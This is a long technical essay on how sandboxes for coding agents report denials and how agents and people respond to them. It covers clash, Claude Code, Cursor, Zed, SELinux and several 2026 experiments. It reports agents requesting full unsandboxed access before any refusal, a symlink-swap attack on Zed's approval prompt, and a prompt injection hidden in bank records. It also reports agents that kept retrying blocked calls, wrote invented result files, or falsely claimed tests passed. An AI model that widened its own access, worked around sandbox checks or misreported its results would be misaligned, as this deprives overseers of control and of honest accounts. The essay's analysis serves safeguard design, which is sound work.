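Some tools act on the log without checking what effect a denial had. On macOS, the task runner that vznjs documents marks a task as failed if the log contains any violation. This catches programs that ignore a refusal and continue with incomplete data, but it would also fail a task whose shell tried to open the terminal, unless the sandbox's profile allows that.

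### clash: a log, error text and a suggested rule

Clash, an open-source permission tool for coding agents, combines the log with the command's own output. The source code in *clash 0.5.1* shows the steps for file access:

1. After a sandboxed command exits, clash searches the macOS log for denials and saves them in an audit file for the session.
2. It discards known noise, such as denials for /dev/dtracehelper, which programs touch as they start. It also discards any denial of something that its own policy allows, because another program's sandbox must have caused it.
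3. It searches the command's output for "operation not permitted" or "permission denied", and extracts file paths with a set of patterns for the error styles of common programming languages. It keeps the paths that its policy doesn't cover.
4. It merges the results and sends the agent a hint with a command that would widen the policy. The hint also tells the agent not to retry until someone has updated the policy.

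The newer *clash 0.6.1* uses the same two sources and the same noise list. On Linux, clash relies on the error text alone.

Checking each denial against the policy is a good idea that any harness could copy, since a harness has its own policy to hand. The hint is less good. In version 0.5.1 it leaves out the refused operation and the file, although clash has found both, and prints only a directory to open up. For Rose's foo.txt, the code would produce this suggestion:

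```
clash sandbox add-rule --name <SANDBOX> --path "/Users/nornagon"
  --allow "read + write + create"
```

The command needed to create one file, but the suggested rule would let it read and change nearly everything the user owns. For the terminal denials, clash would probably suggest a similar rule for /dev, which contains the computer's devices, because /dev/tty is not on its noise list. If the sandbox blocked an attempt to read a private key in ~/.ssh, clash would suggest allowing the command to read, write and create files anywhere in ~/.ssh.

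Suggesting a rule for a directory can work where a rule for the exact file would not. Clash's tests include an error from a real bug report, in which a program failed to open a file called perms.3199984107 in the folder ~/.fly. The number looks random. If the program picks a new one each time, a rule for that exact file, which is what Landstrip would suggest, would be useless on the next run, and ~/.fly would be the narrowest target that works. A hint that showed the refused file next to the suggested directory would let the person judge whether the wider rule made sense.

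The error text can also lead clash to report the wrong cause. Suppose a command tries to read /etc/shadow, the file of encrypted passwords. Linux doesn't let ordinary users read this file, with or without a sandbox, so the command prints "Permission denied". If clash's policy doesn't let the command write in /etc, clash treats the error as a sandbox denial and suggests a rule that opens the directory. Adding the rule wouldn't make the read succeed, and the rule would stay in force afterwards.

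### What Claude Code reports

Claude Code reports blocked connections better than blocked files because its own proxy controls network access and can keep a connection waiting while a person decides. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, a command that needs a new host stays in the sandbox during that wait, and users who approve actions by hand get a prompt, so they can allow the host before anything fails.

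The proxy sometimes includes a reason in its response when it refuses a request. If an allowed name such as myapp.test points to the developer's own computer, the proxy returns a 403 with the message "resolved to a loopback address". From this, the developer can work out that the missing rule is an entry for the address itself.

For other failures, the documentation has a troubleshooting list arranged by symptom, and many of the symptoms don't suggest that a sandbox is the cause. For example, the testing tool jest hangs, text that a command copies never reaches the clipboard, and command-line tools written in Go report security certificate errors. A database driver that bypasses the proxy may report "Operation not permitted" on macOS and "Network is unreachable" on Linux.

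Git's error is more accurate. If `git merge` needs to replace a file that the sandbox protects, the merge fails with "unable to unlink old" and the file's name. The documented remedy is to approve a retry outside the sandbox or to run the command by hand. Either way, the whole merge runs with the user's full access to replace one file. For most protected files, the only other option is to turn off file isolation, so the person mainly needs to check that the merge should be changing that file.

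A developer can check which permission was missing by typing `/sandbox` and opening a tab that shows the current settings, including directories where commands can't write. But this only works for someone who already suspects the sandbox and knows the path involved.

### A blocked socket that looks like a rejected key

Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide to running Claude Code in a restricted setup, describes a failure in which the error comes from the wrong permission system. An agent tries to upload code to a server with `git push`, over the encrypted login protocol SSH. It gets this:

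```
Permission denied (publickey).
```

Normally this means that the server rejected the user's login key. Here the key is fine. SSH can leave keys with a background program called ssh-agent, which is unrelated to AI agents and signs login requests on the user's behalf. Other programs reach it through a Unix socket, a connection point that looks like a file. The failure develops in three stages:

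1. The sandbox refuses the connection to the socket, and SSH gets "Operation not permitted".
2. SSH continues without the key.
3. The server turns down a login that came without a valid key.

The agent sees only the last refusal, which is correct. A person who believed it might create a new key and register it with the server, which wouldn't help. Or they might copy a private key to a folder that the agent can read, which might work but would be far riskier than opening the socket. In the terms of a denial message, the operation was a connection, the target was the socket, and the missing authority was an entry in Claude Code's list of allowed sockets.

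Magpie's guide has several more errors like this:

| What the person sees | What it suggests | What the sandbox blocked |
|---|---|---|
| "No private key found" when signing a change | The key is missing | The connection to ssh-agent |
| "Couldn't load public key", followed by "No such file or directory" | Somebody deleted the file | Reading the file, which exists |
| "Address already in use" in a test | Another program has the port | A connection to the developer's own computer |
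| "Is the docker daemon running?" | Docker, which runs software in containers, is off | The connection to Docker's socket |
| An empty list of Podman virtual machines | None exist | Reading the folder that describes them |

When a different program tries to open the unreadable public key, it reports "Operation not permitted". The error text depends on the program as much as on the sandbox, so a tool that searches for fixed phrases will miss some refusals, including any that produce only an empty list.

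In Magpie, a script runs after every command, compares the output with the errors in the guide, and prints a link to the matching entry. The script can't distinguish a blocked socket from a key the server rejected, because both produce the same line. A separate diagnostic provides better evidence by testing each suspected restriction directly. Unlike clash's suggestions, the guide's fixes are narrow and come with warnings. For example, one fix allows access to a single public key file and includes a warning never to open the rest of ~/.ssh.

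On Linux, a user can't allow just the one socket. Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks a program from creating any Unix socket, which happens before the program specifies which socket it will connect to. The only setting that lifts the block allows access to every socket visible inside the sandbox. Magpie's alternative is to run only the blocked command outside the sandbox.

After fixing the socket, a developer may also run into another refusal. According to Anthropic's documentation, `git push` over SSH fails inside the sandbox on macOS even when the host is allowed, because the connection can't log in to the sandbox's proxy. A developer who has just opened the socket could easily conclude that the change was too small and grant broader access. Switching the repository's address to HTTPS would solve the problem without any further access to sockets.

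### SELinux and audit2allow

SELinux, the Linux security layer that defeated Multiview in 12 cases, has logged detailed denials for many years, but they can still lead people to grant more access than needed. SELinux gives every process and file a label, and its rules use those labels instead of file paths.

Suppose an agent builds a web page in a developer's home directory and moves it to the web server's folder. The file keeps its old label, so SELinux stops Apache from reading it. A shortened, invented record in SELinux's format looks like this:

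```
avc: denied { read } for pid=2211 comm="httpd" name="index.html"
  scontext=system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0
  tcontext=unconfined_u:object_r:user_home_t:s0 tclass=file
```

The operation is reading, the subject is Apache's process (httpd), and the target is index.html. The two long strings are the labels of the process and the file, and they show the cause, which is that processes labelled `httpd_t` may not read files labelled `user_home_t`. Someone who knows SELinux sees at once that a web page shouldn't have a home-directory label, but the strings mean little to most other people. Landlock identifies targets in a similar way, according to Salaün, but its records use file paths and names such as `fs.write_file`, which are easier to follow.

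audit2allow spares administrators from reading the labels. For this record it would write:

```
allow httpd_t user_home_t:file read;
```

With this rule, SELinux allows the web server to read ordinary files in every user's home directory, not just index.html. The right fix is to run restorecon, which gives the file the correct label for its new folder without changing any rules. Red Hat advises checking for a wrong label, as in this case, before using audit2allow.

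audit2allow can also process the entire log at once. It then writes rules for every denial there, including the harmless ones and any that stopped an attack. A harness that turned Codex's four denials into four rules would make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

To reduce noise in the log, an SELinux policy can include "dontaudit" rules, which tell SELinux not to log certain operations when it refuses them. If one of those refusals turns out to matter, the administrator has to turn logging back on and reproduce the failure.

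### Denials that matter without causing the failure

Showing only the denial that made a command fail would also be a mistake. Suppose a developer has blocked access to ~/.ssh, which Claude Code lets commands read by default, and an agent runs `npm install` in a project that allows install scripts. The installation fails because npm can't write to its cache. A dependency's install script also tries to read the developer's private key, is refused, and continues without reporting an error. If the developer saw only the cache denial, they would know why the installation failed but miss the attempt to read the key, which is the better reason not to rerun the command outside the sandbox.

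Salaün suggests that a flood of Landlock records means either an attack or a bug in the policy. A shell that tries to open its own terminal is arguably neither, so some filtering is unavoidable. A cautious harness could hide only a short list of known harmless targets, put the denial that matches the program's error first, and show the rest below it. An invented report on the npm case might read:

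```
npm install failed. The sandbox refused to let npm create a file.
Target:            /Users/dana/.npm/_cacache/tmp/4f1c
Missing authority: /Users/dana/.npm is not in your writable
                   directories.

The sandbox also blocked this during the same command:
  node (process 4432) tried to read /Users/dana/.ssh/id_ed25519

Hidden: 2 attempts to open the terminal.
```

On macOS, a harness could assemble this from the system log, its own policy and a list of the processes it started, although the log might drop an entry. Under bubblewrap on Linux, it could reconstruct the first part from npm's error message and the policy. The attempt to read the key would leave no record, because the install script would have found no such file.

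## How Cursor and Zed ask for wider access after a denial

When a sandbox blocks an agent, the developer often sees only the agent's request for wider access, not a report of what was blocked. The vendors of Cursor and Zed, two code editors with built-in agents, have described how their agents make these requests, and users have posted complaints about Cursor's. These accounts don't measure whether people make good decisions about the requests. The closest experiments tested people answering permission requests from phone apps.

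### Cursor's change to what the agent reads

When a Cursor agent runs a command, it can attach a request for extra permissions. It can ask for "network", or for "all", which lets the command run outside the sandbox. The user then gets an approval prompt.

*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how Cursor got its agents to use these requests. Cursor's developers first rewrote the command tool's description to explain which access commands had and how to ask for more. They then ran Cursor's internal benchmark with and without the sandbox. Agents often ran a blocked command again and again without changing the permissions.

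In response, Cursor changed the result an agent gets when a command fails so that it names the sandbox constraint responsible and, in some cases, recommends escalation. Haugland reports that agents then recovered "far more gracefully" and that benchmark performance improved significantly, but gives no figures for either.

The post reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Sandboxed agents can run most commands without asking, so they would probably stop less often whatever their error messages contained.

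A higher benchmark score also wouldn't show that agents were asking for the right access. An agent that requested "all" after every failure would stop repeating blocked commands too, and it would finish more tasks if the benchmark granted its requests. Haugland doesn't report how broad the requests were. Cursor added the constraint and the recommendation together, so its results can't separate their effects.

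### A request for everything

In the forum thread *Agent preemptively uses required_permissions*, a user of a May 2026 version of Cursor reports that the agent requested "all" permissions on its first attempt to look inside a Java library, before the sandbox had refused anything. The library was in ~/.m2, a folder of downloaded packages that the user had already added to the sandbox's readable paths.

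Earlier in the same session, the agent had read files in ~/.m2 inside the sandbox. After a build command ran with wider access, the agent began asking for "all" every time. When the user ran one of the commands in the sandbox by hand, the read succeeded. The command still returned exit code 1, which usually signals an error, because its text search found no matches.

A reply in the thread suggests a cause. Every command that ran in the sandbox apparently returned a message suggesting that the agent use "all" if it thought the sandbox had made the command fail. If so, Cursor attached the message whether or not the sandbox had refused anything, so it was not a denial message. The agent had to guess whether the sandbox had blocked a command, and a search with no matches looks much like a failure.

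This is one user's experience and a tentative diagnosis, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it does suggest that harnesses should recommend escalation only after the sandbox has recorded a refusal, and then only the permission that would lift it. For a blocked connection, that would be "network" at most.

As a workaround, the reply suggests starting a new chat or adding the commands to a list that Cursor runs automatically, whatever permissions the agent requests. The list stops the prompts, but if the agent keeps requesting "all", it presumably also lets those commands run outside the sandbox without the user noticing.

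Other users had the opposite problem, where approving a command didn't give it the access it needed. In *How many times do we need to see the correction*, a user approved commands that needed the network, such as git, but they failed because Cursor ran them with few permissions. The agent then tried again "with full permissions". The user in *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying* got tired of similar failures and began writing rules telling the agent to skip the sandbox. Those rules grant too much access in advance. A first prompt that offered network access for only the command being approved might have prevented them.

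A prompt should also mention any rule that approval would override. In *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, a user set a project to deny all network access but found that an agent could still request "network". If the user approved, the command got access despite the setting. Someone who didn't write the setting, or has forgotten it, might approve without realizing this.

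(Cursor has changed its approval system more than once. Cursor's documentation also describes an Auto-review mode, in which users can list in plain English the actions they always want to review themselves.)

### Zed's prompt

Zed's agent can ask for much narrower access than "all". According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, its prompt can request any of these:

| Type of access | Narrow request | Broad request |
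|---|---|---|
| Network | Named hosts, such as github.com or *.npmjs.org | Any host |
| Writing files | Named paths | Anywhere except Git's own data |
| Whole command | None | Run without the sandbox |

The person can allow the request for one tool action, for the rest of the conversation (which Zed calls a thread), or always. Zed saves an "always" answer in its settings file, where the person can later delete it.

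The person can choose how long a grant lasts, but the agent chooses how broad the request is. If the request is too broad, Zed advises the person to deny it and tell the agent to ask for less. That works, but it takes another exchange with the agent, and the person has to know what a smaller request would look like. If the request came with a list of alternatives, like the ones in Multiview's reports, the person could grant narrow access as easily as broad access.

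A sandboxed command can never get permission to write to a repository's .git folder, because it could leave scripts there that Git would later run outside the sandbox. On Windows, Zed also rejects network requests for particular hosts, so an agent that needs one host has to ask for all of them. A request for all hosts on Windows therefore isn't evidence that the agent is overreaching.

Zed also requires the agent to give a reason, which the prompt displays. The prompt appears before the action runs, so it lists the hosts and paths the agent expects to need, and the sandbox may not have refused anything yet. If a command has already failed, Zed advises asking the agent why it needs the access, but that answer also comes from the agent.

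### What the sandbox observed and what the agent wrote

A prompt about the npm installation could contain three statements, and the person has different grounds for believing each:

| Statement | Where it comes from | What the person can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox refused npm's connection to registry.npmjs.org | The sandbox's record | The refusal happened |
| The agent requests access to registry.npmjs.org | The agent, with the sandbox enforcing the limit | Approval opens only this host, even if the agent doesn't need it |
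| "I need to install a date library" | The agent | Nothing, until somebody checks it |

The sandbox can detect a connection but not its purpose. The harness may have a record of which command made the connection and what task the user set, and a person can compare the agent's reason with both. Hostile text in a web page or a project's files can also influence the reason an agent gives.

The limit in the second row is reliable only if the sandbox opens exactly what the prompt displayed. Zed's announcement of the feature describes an attack that exploits a mismatch between the two. An agent that can write to a folder, /foo, asks for write access to /foo/bar, which looks harmless because the agent can already write there. Just after the user clicks "allow", a second agent replaces /foo/bar with a link to the user's home directory. If the sandbox followed the link, it would open the home directory,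 and the attacker could add a login key there.

Zed's sandbox detects the swap and refuses to run the command. For projects stored on a Windows drive, Zed can't guarantee that the path will still lead to the same folder, although its developers failed to exploit the weakness in their own tests.

Phones provide some evidence that people confuse the system's statements with the requester's. When an iPhone app asks to use the camera, Apple's dialog includes an explanation written by the app's developer. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, asked 179 iPhone users who had written it. 47.5% thought the system had, and another 7.2% didn't know. (Two of the authors later ran the SECLOG experiment.)

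Some people interviewed by Shen, Wei and colleagues had assumed that developers couldn't have written the explanations because the text looked the same in every app. The researchers suggest that the dialog should show the source of the explanation. According to *SCOPE* (2026), Android writes the whole permission dialog, and an app has to put any explanation of its own on a separate screen.

If a harness prints an agent's reason in the harness's own typeface and under its own heading, people may make the same mistake as on the iPhone and think the reason comes from the harness. Labelling the reason as the agent's would be easy, but the survey didn't test whether a label changes what people decide.

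### Whether the content of a reason matters

A mislabelled reason matters more because people do not reliably reject bad reasons. In 2014, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues tested how phone users respond to reasons, in an online experiment with 772 people and requests for six kinds of data or functions. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) reports that people approved more requests when the app gave a reason, whatever the reason said.

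*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) also found that explanations raised approvals, in a study of 473 people using mock apps. The explanations made people feel better about their decisions too, particularly when the app showed them at launch. But all the explanations followed one standard wording, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed a poor explanation.

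Berke and Johnson's own experiment had a different result. They showed 2,579 Android users location requests from three imaginary apps and varied the reason. The uninformative reason was "Your location is needed for app functionality." This table shows the share of people who allowed access, either to their precise location or to an approximate one:

| App | No reason | Fuller reason | Uninformative reason | Reason that mentions advertising |
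|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | 59.1% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| Local news | 84.5% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Ride sharing | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% |

The type of app made a large difference, but the researchers found no significant effect of the reasons. Only 32% of participants could identify the last reason they had seen, or correctly answer that there had been none, and the reasons had no significant effect among them either.

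It isn't clear why Tan and colleagues saw approvals rise and Berke and Johnson didn't. Reasons were fairly new on iPhones in 2014, and people may have stopped noticing them since. The choices in the 2026 experiment were also hypothetical, so participants had little to lose by ignoring the text. (Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, report the same result, but apparently from the same 2,579 people, so it isn't a replication.)

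Neither experiment found that people reliably turned down requests with poor reasons, and this is the more important result for agents. A wallpaper app has no obvious need for a user's location, but more than half of the participants gave it access, even when the app mentioned advertising.

Agents' reasons might work differently because an agent can write a new one to fit each task, while an app's developer writes one text for everybody. That could make the reasons more useful or make false ones more convincing, and we can't tell which from the phone studies.

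Facts about what an app would do with the access had more effect. In a second survey by Shen, Wei and colleagues, 1,200 people answered simulated requests, then answered them again with an added message. One message was that the app would use the data even when the person wasn't using the app. All the unfavourable messages led a significant share of those who had first allowed access to change their minds, while fewer than half of the favourable ones had a significant effect. Some respondents may have switched because they guessed the message was meant to sway them. Still, the result favours using a prompt's limited space to describe what approval would allow.

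### Three requests for one installation

Suppose the sandbox has refused npm's connection to registry.npmjs.org, and the agent asks for more access so it can finish installing the date library. It could make any of three requests in Zed:

| Request | What approval opens | When the access ends |
|---|---|---|
| The registry, once | registry.npmjs.org | When the tool action finishes |
| The registry, always | registry.npmjs.org | When somebody deletes the saved setting |
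| Unrestricted network access | Every host | Depends on the duration the person chooses |

The agent could honestly give the same reason, "I need to install a date library", for all three requests, so the reason doesn't help the person decide which to approve. The sandbox's record is more useful because it names one host, which supports either of the first two requests but not the third.

The record doesn't show how long the access should last. If the project rarely adds packages, allowing the registry once is enough. A developer who installs packages every day might reasonably allow it always, but the setting will also apply to later, unrelated tasks. Allowing it for the rest of the thread is a compromise when the agent is likely to try several versions of a library, but the agent keeps the access even if it reads a malicious web page an hour later.

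The request should also name the exact host. Zed's documentation gives *.npmjs.org as an example of a saved setting, which covers every host under npmjs.org even though the sandbox refused only one.

Unrestricted access is far riskier, because Zed lets sandboxed commands read most of the computer's files by default. A malicious install script could therefore read a private key, and the network block stops it from sending that key to an attacker. Allowing every host "once" hardly reduces this risk, since a script can upload a key in a moment. On Windows, where Zed offers no narrower option, the developer should at least check that install scripts are off before approving the request.

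A harness could compare the request with the refusal and point out any difference. An invented prompt for the third request might read:

```
The agent is asking for more network access.

The sandbox recorded that it refused npm's connection to registry.npmjs.org on port 443 because that host is not in the user's allowed hosts. The agent asked for access to any host, for every command from now on. The agent's written reason, which was not checked, was "I need to install a date library."

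The request covers more than the sandbox refused.
You can refuse it, or allow only registry.npmjs.org:
  [once]  [for this thread]  [always]
```

The harness can show the first part only if it lets the command reach the blocked connection before asking, as Claude Code does. Zed asks too early to do this unless an earlier attempt has failed.

It is sometimes reasonable for an agent to request more access than it was just refused. A command may stop at the first blocked host before trying the second one it needs, as with the mirror that redirected downloads to Amazon's storage. An agent that knows about the redirect would be right to ask for both hosts at once. The prompt should then list the second host as one the agent expects to need, so the developer can see that the sandbox has no record of it.

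## Experiments on agents given bare and explained denials

An agent usually reads a denial before anyone else does, so its reaction determines what reaches the person overseeing it. It may ask for wider access, retry the command, look for a permitted alternative, give up, or carry on with made-up results. Several papers from 2026 measured these reactions, but they tested agents without human overseers, so they can't show what a person would decide.

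### Twelve agents with only system errors

Boundary-Bench, by Davidovich and colleagues, shows how agents cope when they get only bare errors. Its strictest policy takes away root's privileges, makes most of the file system read-only and limits network access to a list of allowed hosts.

Each of the twelve agents tried every task three times without restrictions and three times under this policy. The table covers the 82 tasks that the researchers had shown to be solvable within the policy. (A few runs ended in technical errors, so the columns don't quite add up to 100%.)

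| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Davidovich and colleagues conclude that agents do not give up more often under the policy. Their figures support a narrower claim, that agents don't give up quickly. A failed run counts as an early stop only if it is among the shortest tenth of runs on its task. If an agent tried several approaches, decided that the policy ruled them all out and said so, its run would probably count as a wrong solution.

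Even when agents succeeded under the policy, they used 26% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than when they succeeded without restrictions. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs by Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 100 on each of two tasks. On one task, the success rate stayed at 84% but the median cost nearly tripled. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, in which the agent left the blocked route and assembled the tools or data it needed another way.

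These workarounds stayed inside the sandbox, and looking elsewhere was often the right response to a 403. With one exception, whatever a task needed from a blocked host was also available from an allowed one. But the agents had no list of allowed hosts, so they had to try hosts until one worked. Trials that hit the network block averaged 10.5 network denials, while trials that hit a privilege limit averaged 1.4 privilege denials. The researchers attribute the high number of network denials mostly to persistence. Other programs probably caused some of them, because every refused operation is counted and a single installation can try several addresses.

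No group of agents received error messages explaining why they were denied, so Boundary-Bench can't show how many of these attempts a better message would have prevented. It also didn't measure what the agents reported, as a program graded the results and there was nobody to read a report.

### Three effects of a better message

A clearer denial could reduce repeated attempts, help the agent finish its task within the rules, or make its report to the person more accurate. One of these can improve without the others. For example, an agent that gives up at the first refusal doesn't repeat the command, but it doesn't finish the task either. An agent that makes up the missing data also stops repeating the command, but then falsely reports success.

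Three experiments varied the denial message. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that checks a customer-service agent's tool calls against written rules. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested a permission system aimed at hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) varied where an error appears in the agent's conversation and what advice comes with it. All three used open models, most far smaller than those behind commercial coding agents. Stronger models may need explanations less, or may use them better.

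Two other systems, FORGE and Google's Sapien, return detailed denials, but their evaluations had no group given bare ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, and *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system.

In this table, "compared" means that a study measured the effect under different messages. "Counted" means that it reported figures without such a comparison.

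| Study | Repeated attempts | Tasks finished within the rules | Report to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidovich and colleagues (Boundary-Bench) | Counted | Counted | No |
| Sankar and colleagues (LEANGUARD) | Compared | Compared | No |
| Ma and colleagues (MetaPermit) | Compared | Compared | No |
| Woo and colleagues | Compared | Compared only for other kinds of error | Compared |
| Palumbo and colleagues (FORGE) | Counted | Counted | No |
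| Tiffany and colleagues (Sapien) | Counted | Counted | No |

### Repeated attempts

LEANGUARD's agents helped simulated customers with retail orders, flights and phone service. After a bare denial, the agent knew only that its call had not run. An explained denial also included the rule that failed and a hint. If an agent tried to exchange an item before the customer had agreed, the two messages would look roughly like this:

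```
Bare:       The call was not executed.

Explained:  The call was not executed.
            Failed rule: retail.confirmation
            Hint: ask the customer to confirm the exchange.
```

Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 across 1,390 conversations with each kind of denial. Part of the drop came from agents repeating refused actions less often, making about 1.4 attempts per action instead of 1.6. More than half of it came from agents attempting fewer different forbidden actions, 526 instead of 620.

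Perhaps the agent learned a rule from an explanation and followed it for the rest of the conversation. Chance may also have contributed, because the agents ran every conversation afresh and could take different paths before any denial. One of the five models, Qwen3.5-2B, accounts for nearly half of the drop.

MetaPermit's experiment used 70 attack cases and three responses to a forbidden call: an explanation of the condition that failed, the generic message "Tool call denied", or silence. Of the cases with a denial, 56% had at least one more when the agent got the explanation, compared with 70% for the generic message and 77% for silence. Ma and colleagues report no significance test. Judging by the percentages, the last two rates are each based on only about 40 cases, so the differences amount to a few cases.

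These counts are the closest thing to a test of Cursor's claim that agents recover better when the result of a failed command shows which sandbox constraint blocked it. Cursor gave no figures for the claim.

Making an error more prominent can make an agent less likely to stop. Woo and colleagues gave eight models 60 short scenarios in which a tool fails permanently, for example because the agent lacks permission, and the right response is to stop and tell the user. With the ordinary error, seven of the models did so every time. When the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and restated the error in the user's message without any advice, Qwen2.5-7B stopped in only 30% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 60%. Both returned to 100% when the researchers added a sentence saying that neither retrying nor changing the call would help and that the model should tell the user what had happened.

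The eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly ever stopped. Even when the researchers added "Do not call any tool again" to the rewritten message, it had no effect in 60 attempts. When they instead put a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Harness developers who tested only the wording, or only one model, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Finishing the task within the rules

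Sankar and colleagues count a recovery when an agent meets the missing requirement, such as getting the customer's confirmation, and then carries out the action the monitor had refused. Recoveries rose from 34 with bare denials to 48 with explained ones, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of refused actions. If explanations made no difference, a gap this large would occur in about one in 50 experiments. The rates are low partly because the rules prohibited some actions outright, and no further step could have made those actions acceptable.

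The effect on whole tasks is less certain. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no monitor, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explained ones. The difference between bare and explained denials could easily be chance, since one that large would appear in about one in eight experiments if explanations had no effect. Bare denials did significantly worse than no monitor and explained denials did not, but that doesn't show that explanations prevent most of the drop in completed tasks caused by enforcing the rules.

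The results for the largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, show how noisy these figures are. Its success rate was 75.9% with bare denials and 71.2% with explained ones. It solved 43 tasks only in the group with bare denials. For 35 of these, the run in the other group contained no denials, so the explanations can't have caused those failures.

MetaPermit's agents finished 42 of the 70 tasks when denials were explained, 37 when they got the generic message and 35 when they got no message. The five-task difference between explained and generic messages is too small to rule out chance.

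In MetaPermit's attack cases, the agent usually recovers well by dropping the refused call. In one case, a user asks an agent to pay a friend back after a shared dinner, and text hidden in the bank records directs the agent to send money to someone else. MetaPermit refuses that transfer, explains that the input doesn't match the user's request, and tells the agent to make only the calls that the original goal needs. The agent can then pay the friend. If the message had said only that the account was not an approved recipient, the agent might have asked the user to approve the account.

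#### Denials that the agent can resolve by itself

FORGE's evaluation includes a group of agents that look up drug side effects. Each agent must get a supervisor's approval before it queries the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. Agents that only had instructions to do this made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With FORGE enforcing the rule, none got through. The agents read the denial, registered for approval and tried again, and they reached the right answer in all 15 trials, as they had without enforcement. An invented message in this style might read:

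```
Denied: query to api.fda.gov
Missing authority: an approval for this agent's current session
Next step: call register_fda_usage, then retry.
```

Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE with a coding agent, Copilot Chat in the editor VS Code. FORGE blocks `git push` until security scans have covered every recent edit. The agent can run the scans and push again without the person's help.

Denials like these are the easiest to explain to an agent, because the rule's author wants the agent to take the missing step. The same format would be dangerous for a decision that a person should make, such as adding a host to the sandbox's allowed list.

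FORGE was also tested on customer service tasks. On the tasks in which it blocked something, it raised the success rate by 31.1 percentage points for airlines and 8.3 for retail. The comparison agents had the same rules in their instructions but no enforcement, so the results can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the block.

#### Returning the rule's source code

Sapien's denials contain more detail than the others. Before each task, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for it, including small Python functions that check the arguments of each tool call. If a call fails, Sapien tells the agent which argument failed which check and returns the function's source code. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", an invented denial might look like this:

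```
Denied: pay_invoice
The argument "amount" (5200) failed the check is_invoice_amount:

  def is_invoice_amount(amount):
      return any(i["vendor"] == "Acme" and i["amount"] == amount
                 for i in invoices.result)
```

The check requires the amount to match an Acme invoice that the agent has already read. An agent that mistyped the figure could correct it from the invoice. Code is less ambiguous than a one-line summary, but users who don't program would need a plainer version.

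How often agents recovered depended on the tasks. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across many applications, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On the shorter tasks of AgentDojo, agents followed only 17 of 54 refused calls with an allowed one, and they failed 11 of the 20 tasks that had a refusal. Tiffany and colleagues explain that the refusals on AgentDojo mostly blocked the action the task was meant to accomplish, such as changing a payment, so the agent had no other way to complete it.

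Sometimes the policy was wrong. In one case, a check expected a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Anyone who could read the source code could see this kind of mistake. However, Sapien sends denials to the agent instead of asking the user, to avoid burdening them. The agent can't correct the policy, and the user, who might have noticed the mistake at once, may never see the rule.

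Giving an agent the exact rule could also help an attacker who controls it. Tiffany and colleagues' security tests assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely. One test gave an attacking agent the policy and had it search for a way through. Sapien's policies still ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon. Showing a rule does less harm if the rule still works against people who know it. Sapien's rules also cover a single task, so they reveal less than the name of a company-wide AWS policy might.

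#### Suggesting a different request

Multiview and audit2allow deal with a refusal by changing the rules. LEANGUARD also tests changing the request. Its software searches for a call similar to the refused one and proves that the rules allow it. It found a permitted version for 88 of 252 refusals caused by the values in a call, typically in about two milliseconds. Most of the permitted versions sent a refund to the customer's original payment method instead of a different one.

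The researchers ran this search after the conversations had ended, so no agent received a suggestion. Such suggestions are attractive for permission systems because accepting one doesn't widen anyone's access. In the npm example, a harness could suggest a company's own copy of the registry if the sandbox already allows access to it.

Woo and colleagues summarize two other experiments, with conflicting results. In one, by Ray and Goyal, feedback that named permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks a model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. In the other, on agents that write database queries, raw errors worked about as well as more detailed feedback. Extra detail may have added little there because database errors often identify the mistake already, whereas a bare 403 leaves out much more.

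### What the agent tells the person

Only Woo and colleagues tested whether agents report a refusal accurately. They ran Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on six small projects with two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In each project, the agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests. In one version of the tasks, the service answered every request with a 403 error and a message saying that a token was required. The agent had no token, so any result file it wrote would contain invented data.

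Half of the runs used the ordinary error as Python printed it. In the other half, the software that prepares the conversation for the model added a user message after the failed call. The message restated the call and the error, then gave the same advice as before, that retrying or changing the call wouldn't help and the model should tell the user.

| | Ordinary error | Error restated with advice |
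|---|---|---|
| Runs that reported the access problem | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Runs that wrote an invented result file | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Average requests to the service, Qwen3-8B | 7.7 | 1 |
| Average requests to the service, Qwen3-32B | 3.8 | 1 |

Seven is a lenient count. The researchers first identified reports by searching for keywords, then read all the final messages. Among the seven, one agent claimed that the tests had passed, one only listed possible causes, and two reported the error but left an invented result file in the project. The user therefore got an accurate account and no false data in three of the 12 runs.

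If the restated error made no difference, a split of 12 against 7 would occur in about one in 27 experiments, by Fisher's exact test. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six tasks and two fairly small models, and stronger models may report refusals more reliably.

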